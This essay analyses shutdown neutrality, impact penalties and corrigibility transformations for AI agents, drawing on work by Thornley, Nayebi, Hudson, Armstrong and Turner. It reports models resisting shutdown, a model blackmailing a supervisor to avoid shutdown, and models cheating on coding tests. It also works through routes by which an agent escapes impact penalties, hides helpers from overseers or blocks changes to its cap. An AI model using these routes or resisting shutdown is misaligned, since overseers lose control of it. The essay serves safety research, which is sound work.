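Nayebi also asks what anyone can verify if an attacker rewrites the agent's values. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that violates them if and only if the program eventually stops. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This result doesn't prevent developers from verifying particular agents.

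Nayebi argues that checking whether an agent is safe is feasible for a limited number of steps. However, the test in the proof passes an agent if its estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter, so it would usually pass one that misbehaves in 10% of runs, even though the definition of safety requires a chance of zero.

### Does the low-impact term limit gathering?

The low-impact term mainly protects reversibility and the off-switch. Nayebi introduces it as a penalty for moves that permanently remove future options. The suggested auxiliary measures include whether people can still shut the agent down, whether its power supply is intact and whether its values are unchanged. None of them measures money or compute. A developer could add a measure that does, but the term averages changes across all the measures, so with ten measures even the largest possible change in one has an impact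 of only 0.1.

In the workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, Nayebi writes that "accumulating options is also suboptimal" for this agent. He argues that the second term rewards keeping the switch as accessible as it was, not making it more accessible, and that diverse auxiliary measures will penalize options that conflict with one another. The first reason concerns only the switch, and the second depends on which measures the developers choose. The paper has no theorem on how much an agent may gather.

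The workshop version also changes the baseline. The 2025 version compared the world after the agent's move with the world before it. The workshop version compares the world after the move with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for one step, as the original attainable-utility penalty does. But every comparison starts from the latest state of the world, so the penalty never counts the total an agent has built up.

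Nayebi offers two ways to handle very small impacts, and they have opposite effects on resource gathering. Suppose the only auxiliary measure is the share of a company's compute that the agent controls.

The first method rounds every impact up to a multiple of some minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, buying a single extra processor incurs a penalty of 2.5 with the example weights. No task result can outweigh that within one round, so the agent won't buy even the processors it needs. If the gains from a purchase over many rounds would outweigh the penalty, the agent does best to buy as much as it wants at once. Taking half of the company's compute in one step incurs a penalty of 2.5, while taking it in ten instalments incurs a total of 25.

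The second method ignores impacts up to a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.05, the agent can take all of the company's compute in twenty steps of 5% without penalty.

In practice, requiring approval would probably limit resource gathering more than the penalty does. The agent has to ask before each purchase, and a person who sees an excessive request can refuse it. Approval works less well against a series of modest requests, because the truthfulness term doesn't require the agent to mention the running total. It also slows the agent to the speed of the person reading its requests.

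The penalty may give the agent a reason to get itself switched off. The proof assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message with no impact. Suppose instead that an approved purchase has an impact of 0.5 and a task reward of 1, while shutdown has no measured impact and no task reward. A truthful message that gets the purchase approved scores 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5. An equally truthful message that persuades the person to turn the agent off by dwelling on the risks scores 10 + 6 = 16. Nayebi points out that truthfulness stops an agent from talking people into shutdown for false reasons, but it would not rule out this message, because the reasons it gives are true.

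The later workshop version claims less about practical use than the 2025 version, which called the framework "implementable" and suggested how to estimate each term in current language models. The workshop version describes the framework as a formal solution and says it isn't a turn-key one for those models.

### A reward for varying the length of the run

Research on neutrality has gone further in practice. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which discourages them from repeating the same run length.

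The agent plays the same gridworld several times in a row and can't tell one round from another. It collects coins, and it can press a button that postpones the end of the round. Its reward in round i for collecting coins worth c is:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, N is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, repeating the first round's length in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05.

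The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this reward does both perfectly.

The neutrality score measures how random the agent's choice of run length is. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always picks the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

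They trained simple agents in this gridworld and eight others, and found that the agents became useful and neutral. Training took only slightly longer than with a conventional reward. These agents used a table with a separate entry for each situation, so the results are little evidence of how neutrality carries over to new situations.

### Neutrality in neural networks and language models

Cullen and colleagues studied that question in 2026. They trained neural networks on many gridworlds using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on gridworlds the networks hadn't seen.

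| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, conventional reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

On new gridworlds, the DReST agents were more useful and more neutral than the conventional agents. The conventional agents had done better on the training gridworlds, and the researchers suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those gridworlds.

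Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned four open language models on 2,048 written scenarios. In most scenarios, the model chose between early and late shutdown, and between better and worse work. After DReST training, the models chose fairly randomly between shutdown times and almost always picked the better work.

The more important test used a kind of choice that was not in the models' training. In one scenario, a model writes a legal brief and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown. The brief scores 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time on a script that manages the model's own running, which cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes expected score writes the script. A neutral model doesn't, because the brief scores lower whether shutdown is early or late.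 A second test used scenarios in which influencing shutdown brought only a small gain in expected score.

The table shows how often each model paid to influence shutdown.

| Model | Main test, conventional reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, conventional reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
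| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved all four models toward neutrality, but none came close to it. A neutral model would never give something up to influence its shutdown, and even the best model did so in about two-thirds of its answers on the main test. Thornley's proposal depends on random choice in training leading to neutrality under uncertainty, which happened only partially at best here. This doesn't contradict the theory, which also requires agents to meet several other conditions that these models may not satisfy.

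More random answering can't be the whole explanation for DReST's effect, because noise pushes rates towards 50%, and two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test. The models also still made sensible choices in most control scenarios. The numbers come from a rerun with larger models, after the researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results.

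Neither study included an impact penalty or measured resource gathering. In the gridworlds, collecting more coins is the task itself. One control test is somewhat relevant to gathering. It offered an action that changed the shutdown time, raised the score for at least one of the two shutdown times and lowered it for neither. The DReST models chose this action in 95% to 100% of answers. Neutrality requires this choice, just as it requires an agent to take a useful resource when doing so has no downside.

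### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects to the safety tax, which is the reward an agent loses by not favouring longer runs. The tax is modest in Thornley and colleagues' main gridworld, where an agent that always presses the button to lengthen its run can collect 3 and a neutral agent averages 2.5. But if the coin in the long run were worth 100, the agent that always presses could collect 100, while the neutral agent would average 51. The neutral agent's usefulness would still get a perfect score of 1, because it is scored only against agents that chose the same run length.

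Thornley and colleagues chose that definition because scoring agents on total coins would give the highest score to an agent that always prefers the longer run, which is the preference they want to avoid. They also report that the "shutdownability tax" is small, by which they mean the extra training time. That doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, which is about what the agent achieves once trained.

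A better reply is that deployed agents can never be certain how long they will run, so they don't have to choose a run length at random. This removes the random choice from Thorstad's example, but some of the drawback remains.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a person will shut an agent down this evening. The agent could cut that chance to 10% by spending $1 on a request for more time. If it kept running, its night's work would earn its user $100. The request would gain $79 on average, but the neutral agent doesn't make it, because asking would leave it $1 worse off at each run length. The user could avoid this loss by deciding about extra time without waiting for a request. It isn't known how often such cases arise in real work, and Cullen and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

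Thorstad also argues that developers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting this drawback. That is reasonable for a chatbot that a person can close at any time, but less persuasive for agents that control money or servers, because finding out could itself cause large losses.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to make agents accept shutdown at no cost in performance. An agent is corrigible, in Hudson's sense, if its goal gives it no reason to avoid changes that people request through an agreed channel, and shutdown counts as one such change. The method has three steps:

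1. Give the agent a free option to refuse any change, so that it has no reason to spend anything on preventing one.
2. For each action, predict the total reward that the original goal would bring if the agent took the action and refused all changes.
3. Pay the agent that predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, and add a small bonus if it accepts. The agent cares only about this immediate payment.

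In Hudson's example, a robot can walk straight to its target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first detour to a button that disables such requests. Under the original goal, the best option is to walk straight and refuse requests. The transformed goal gives the robot the same reward for walking straight and accepting requests as the original goal gave for walking straight and refusing them, plus the bonus, so the robot walks straight and accepts requests. Hudson proves that until someone requests a change, the transformed agent performs as well as the original one.

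In Hudson's first gridworld experiment, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating on the tests, and told them a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The models received the transformed goal as an instruction, with no extra training.

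| | Goal is to pass, no way to disable the monitor | Goal is to pass, able to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to cheat | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The instruction almost eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown, but the models cheated as often as before. Neutrality leaves the same gap.

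Hudson's method would not restrain gathering in Thornley's Work or Steal case either. If the agent could refuse shutdown, it would make $102 in total by stealing and $101 by working. The method rewards the transformed agent according to these predictions, so the agent steals and then accepts the shutdown that follows. This calculation isn't in Hudson's paper, but it follows directly from the method. An agent that performs exactly as well as the original will also gather as much as the original would have if it could refuse shutdown.

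Hudson argues that neutral agents may perform worse and that they treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The second criticism has some merit, because a neutral agent keeps giving weight to long runs after it learns that shutdown is almost certain. But the transformed agent plans as if it will refuse every shutdown command, so it may also start a long project just before it is turned off.

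Hudson's paper comes closest of this work to recommending the combination. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can ask it to stop. He suggests that conservative methods could help, citing the attainable-utility penalty and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but the paper doesn't test either method.

Designers could add an attainable-utility penalty to the original goal before the transformation, but they would again need to choose its baseline carefully. Hudson's theorem covers only goals that place no intrinsic value on whether the agent's goal is preserved. A penalty that treats shutdown as a loss of ability might violate that condition.

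### What current shutdown tests measure

Tests on widely used language models measure only whether the models resist shutdown. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, a model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further maths problems after being warned of shutdown. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. When they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

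Thorstad also describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had supplied this source of influence, so the test doesn't show how much influence a model would gather for itself.

Both tests measure how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown, and neither measures what it acquires beforehand. A model that rented a thousand servers before the warning and then complied at once would get a perfect score.

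## Which ways of gaining power does the combination leave open?

An agent that is neutral about shutdown and incurs an attainable-utility penalty can still gain power by acting through a helper, making commitments in advance, or resisting changes to the penalty. It can also gain power simply because people lose the ability to stop it. Neutrality limits only what the agent gives up to influence how long it runs, and the penalty limits only what the agent itself could achieve.

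### A helper that the penalty doesn't count

Stuart Armstrong described the best-known of these routes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). His example is a gridworld with a robot, the parts for a second robot, and two buttons. The first robot's task is to get any robot onto the blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to get any robot onto the red button, and its attainable utility for that goal is γ^d, where γ is the discount rate and d is the number of steps the first robot would take to reach the red button.

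Suppose the penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step. The robot can then escape it as follows:

1. It assembles the helper without legs. Its own walk to the red button stays the same length, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever serves the task.
3. It attaches the legs. The robot could still walk to the red button just as fast, and the idle helper can't interfere in time, so there is still no penalty.
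4. It does nothing from then on. With this baseline, an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty, whatever its helper does.

More generally, the robot can program the helper to watch it. If the robot ever starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the helper assists or hinders it just enough to keep the robot's attainable utility for that goal unchanged. Otherwise the helper is free to act. Attainable utility is defined by what would happen if the robot did pursue the auxiliary goal, so the penalty reflects only how the helper would behave in that case.

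Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020) shows how much power this can release. Some squares in a long corridor give a robot the permanent ability to teleport, which is the only way to reach the red button. A heavy penalty therefore keeps the robot two moves away from the nearest such square. The robot builds a helper, which walks straight to the square and teleports to the blue button. The robot is still two moves away, so its measured power hasn't changed.

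A baseline in which the robot never acted restrains the helper slightly more. In one layout, the penalty makes the robot take a 28-turn route to the blue button, while a helper could get there in 9, so building the helper saves time if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. The helper must not press the red button, because the robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. But the helper can walk right past the button, while the robot would incur a penalty for doing so. This baseline still limits losses of ability, because the robot would incur a penalty if it had to give its only legs to an independent helper.

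The robot must also give up some control over the helper, because being able to order it onto the red button would count as one of the robot's own abilities. The penalty therefore works better against a staff of obedient helpers than against one independent helper. Developers could try to count the helper's abilities too, but they would need to define what a helper is. Armstrong points out that a rolling boulder could do the same job, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it changed its goal.

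Neutrality doesn't close this gap. Suppose that control of a supplier's account is worth 15 to an agent however long it runs, and would double the agent's attainable utility, which counts as a scaled impact of 1. The penalty's weight, λ, is 20, and building an independent helper would lower the agent's utility by 1.

| Option | Value at every run length |
|---|---|
| Leave the account alone | 0 |
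| Take control of it directly | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| Build a helper that takes control of it | 15 − 1 = 14 |

In this invented case, Neutrality requires the agent to build the helper. A higher λ wouldn't change that, because the penalty measures an agent's power by what it could do with a different goal, and this measure leaves out the helper's power.

### Turner's responses

In a comment on the *Appendix*, Turner called the gap between measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He regarded it as a flaw in the measure's design, which should be easier to fix than the problem of specifying human values.

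Turner's later version of the penalty replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal, partly to stop the agent from avoiding the penalty by building a helper. To keep this penalty at zero, the helper would have to hold down the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Turner asked why an agent would build such a helper.

Armstrong replied with a trick that Turner credits to a commenter called Ofer. The agent programs the helper to behave differently depending on when the helper is finished. If the agent finishes it on time, at turn N, the helper restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the agent's goal. If the agent finishes it a turn late, the helper pursues the goal at once. Either way, the helper starts on the goal at turn N + 1, so the agent can expect the same total reward whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn. The penalty is based on the difference between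 these two options, so it is zero.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that an agent can defeat the measure by restricting its own future actions. But he doubted the problem was insurmountable, because critics had wrongly declared earlier problems fatal. That is a good reason to keep looking for a solution, but it doesn't give developers one to use now. Penalizing gains in ability by anyone would cover helpers, but another commenter pointed out that it would also give the agent a reason to hold people back.

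### Copies and successors

Thornley discusses helpers because they might resist shutdown. He replies that an agent can copy itself just by copying its parameters, and that the copies will also be neutral. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would be much harder, because the agent would probably need to set up a training process and then solve the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for such a process more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

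This is a reasonable answer for helpers that resist shutdown, but it doesn't cover helpers that escape a penalty, for several reasons:

- A copy can inherit neutrality without inheriting the cap. In Armstrong's account, the helper may have exactly the same goal as the original, including a penalty that still refers to the original's power. If each copy instead limits its own power, the cap applies to each copy separately, so ten copies with budgets of $100 can spend $1,000.
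- The helper may be an ordinary program. A script that buys server time whenever the price falls has no attitude to shutdown, and nobody has to train it.
- People can stop the helper without shutting down the agent, which gives the agent a reason to protect it.

The last point weakens Thornley's argument that neutral agents will act openly. Suppose overseers would find and stop an openly built helper half the time before it got control of the supplier's account. Hiding the helper takes an extra 2 and reduces that chance to 10%. An open helper is then worth 0.5 × 15 − 1 = 6.5 on average, and a hidden one 0.9 × 15 − 3 = 10.5. If this holds at every run length, Neutrality requires the agent to hide the helper.

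Developers can remove the incentive to hide a helper by sending the agent its own shutdown signal whenever they stop a helper, just as they should when they cut off its supplies. In short runs, the helper then gains nothing, whether or not it is hidden. In long runs, nobody has stopped the helper, so it gains 15 either way, and hiding it would only waste 2.

Developers also need to make sure that shutting down an agent stops its subagents. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count shutdown as complete only when any subagents have shut down too. Thornley's suggested definition of shutdown requires only that the agent receive a signal. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of language-model agents and tests whether the agents halt. A developer worried about delegation would need to check whether everything the agent had started also halted.

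### Commitments made in advance

Neutrality has its own gap, as the earlier case with good and bad news showed. In Thornley's original version, Build Robot, the agent can, before the news arrives, build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. This raises the chance of a third step after good news from 20% to 80%. That step would add $3 to the total of $2. After bad news, a third step is certain to happen but adds nothing.

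| Option | Average total in a two-step run | Average total in a three-step run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | $2 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Build it for free | $2 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Build it for $1 | $1 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The robot earns nothing itself and only raises the average for three-step runs. Thornley concludes that Neutrality requires the agent to build the robot when it is free, even though its purpose is to resist shutdown, and that the agent won't build it when it costs $1, because building it is then worse at both run lengths. By the same arithmetic, an agent with Neutrality+ stops building the robot once it costs more than about 42 cents, and Neutrality alone rules it out at about 83 cents.

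An impact penalty could deter the agent from building the robot. Suppose the agent can score 10 on an auxiliary goal if a run lasts three steps and 0 if it lasts two. The robot raises the overall chance of a third step from 0.6 to 0.9, so attainable utility rises from 6 to 9, a scaled impact of 0.5. An agent with Neutrality+ then won't build the robot if λ is above about 0.83, and Neutrality alone rules it out once λ reaches about 1.67. This works only if the penalty uses the real chance of shutdown. If the penalty treats the shutdown risks as fixed, it counts only the robot's usefulness as equipment, which may be very small.

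A clever agent could use Armstrong's trick to avoid even the stronger penalty, by programming the robot to stand aside if the agent ever turned to an auxiliary goal. The attainable utility would stay at 6, so the robot would again incur no penalty. Neither author's work includes this combination. It suggests that a penalty helps block crude commitments but can't be the only safeguard.

Thornley expects most commitments to be fairly benign. Shutting itself down after bad news usually makes it easier for an agent to raise the average of its longer runs. Frequent shutdowns would be a nuisance, but they would not give the agent more power. In Build Robot, suppose the agent can arrange for free to shut down after two steps in 99% of cases with bad news. The average for three-step runs then rises from $2.50 to about $4.86. Adding the robot raises it only to about $4.96, so a robot that cost 6 cents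 would no longer be worth building under Neutrality+.

The agent can also escape the penalty without a helper by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot that disables its ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn aside to press it. Similarly, an agent could put a million dollars in an account that can pay only for its assigned task. This would not make it any better at its auxiliary goals, but the money would give it great influence over whoever it paid.

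Armstrong's helper and Thornley's robot both need something that will act later without a new decision by the agent. Developers could therefore require approval for scheduled jobs, autonomous scripts and contracts that the agent can't cancel. This would hinder some ordinary automation, but it seems more practical than waiting for a measure of power that commitments can't distort.

### Changes to the cap

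Neutrality doesn't make an agent accept a smaller budget or a larger penalty. Thornley notes that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, also requires an agent to let itself be modified and to repair safety measures, but he confines his paper to shutdown.

Suppose developers plan to halve an agent's compute budget, and the update will arrive before the agent's run could end. The smaller budget would lower the agent's utility by 20 at every run length, while blocking the update would lower it by 1. Under Neutrality, the agent must block the update. If the run might end before the update, blocking leaves the agent worse off in the shortest runs, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Under Neutrality+, the agent will still prefer to block the update if the longer runs have enough weight.

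An attainable-utility penalty can discourage an agent from blocking an update that would shrink its budget. If the agent does nothing, the update goes through and its attainable utility falls from 10 to 5. Blocking the update keeps it at 10, which is double the 5 it would otherwise have and so a scaled impact of 1. The agent accepts the smaller budget if λ exceeds 19. The penalty also works when shutdown risks are fixed, because fixing them holds constant only the chances of different run lengths.

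An impact penalty is least reliable at preventing an agent from resisting correction when developers want to increase the penalty's weight, λ. The agent decides whether to resist while the old λ is still in force. If the old λ is too low to prevent excessive resource gathering, it may also be too low to prevent the agent from blocking the increase.

It would be safer to shut the agent down, change the cap and restart it, as in Thornley's plan for retraining. A neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid the shutdown. But developers should make sure that its preferences don't extend beyond the end of its run. Thornley's examples count only what an agent produces before shutdown. An agent that cares about its user's bank balance a year later might spend part of every run arguing against the new cap, or leave its successor instructions for getting around it. Doing so could get it more of what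 it wants at every run length.

### Maintaining control and keeping people informed

Utility indifference does not make helpers obey shutdown commands. Carey and Everitt point out that it also gives an agent no reason to preserve equipment used only for shutdown or to make sure that people give the right instruction. They describe an improvement, causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. Under causal indifference, the agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its influence set the instruction, so it has a reason to prepare for every instruction and to build helpers that will obey, but still no reason to inform people properly.

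Like a causally indifferent agent, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ plans as if it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown. It will maintain equipment that makes short runs go better, such as a system that saves its work. But if Thornley's definition applies, a broken receiver makes the run longer because the shutdown signal never arrives. A neutral agent won't use resources to prevent that.

For example, suppose the receiver needs a new battery, without which the chance of early shutdown falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Fitting the battery would leave the agent 0.1 worse off at each run length, so an agent that follows Neutrality won't fit it. Thornley's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires resistance to be the option that leaves the agent worse off.

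An impact penalty can give the agent a further reason not to maintain its off switch. If the agent does nothing, the switch's battery dies and the agent has a 0.9 chance of staying on. With an auxiliary goal worth 10, its attainable utility is 9. Fitting a new battery reduces that to 5, an impact of 4/9, or about 0.44. Treating the shutdown risk as fixed removes this penalty but gives the agent no reason to do the maintenance. Developers would have to maintain the switch themselves or reward the agent for doing so, perhaps through a separate term like Nayebi's for switch access.

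Carey and Everitt's stricter standard, shutdown instructability, relies on people asking for shutdown whenever it is needed. People who know nothing about the agent's plans could meet this requirement by always asking for shutdown, but the more they know, the less often they have to ask. To ask only when the agent's resource gathering calls for it, they would need to know what the agent holds and has delegated. Neither neutrality nor a penalty on abilities gives the agent a reason to tell them.

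The standard also requires that shutdown do no harm, because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A neutral agent won't give anything up to become indispensable, but it may become so by accident. Suppose a company gives an agent its payroll and then dismisses the only people who know how to run it. The agent's abilities may not change when those people leave, so the penalty may be zero. The agent will still accept shutdown, but the company can't shut it down without disrupting payroll. The company can prevent this by keeping trained staff or a second system that can take over.

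An agent can be shutdown-instructable without limiting its resources. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent benefits people on average, but they acknowledge that it could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more compute. The extra compute would increase the agent's attainable utility, so penalizing that increase could discourage the manipulation.

### Obstruction by accident

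In Thornley's Paperclip Factory case, a neutral agent accidentally covers the only shutdown button. A software agent might similarly delete old login credentials to save money, including one that the emergency stop relied on.

In the earlier version of this case, a penalty based on real risks kept the agent from covering the button once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeded 0.25. If people rarely use the button, λ must be much higher, because covering the button might raise the agent's chance of staying on only from 0.99 to 1. The impact is then about 0.01, so λ would have to exceed about 20 to outweigh the 0.2 paperclips that the agent loses by building elsewhere. The penalty also requires the agent to know that the button is there.

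Thornley's remedy of several independent off-switches works well for an agent that controls very little. As a rough example, suppose there are three switches, and the agent's chance of blocking each one equals the share of the company's systems it has taken over.

| Share of systems taken over | Chance that it blocks all three switches |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 12.5% |
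| 90% | 73% |

Resource gathering therefore weakens the main protection against accidentally obstructing shutdown. A cap that keeps the agent's share of resources small also helps keep the shutdown switches working, even if the penalty behind the cap doesn't account for shutdown.
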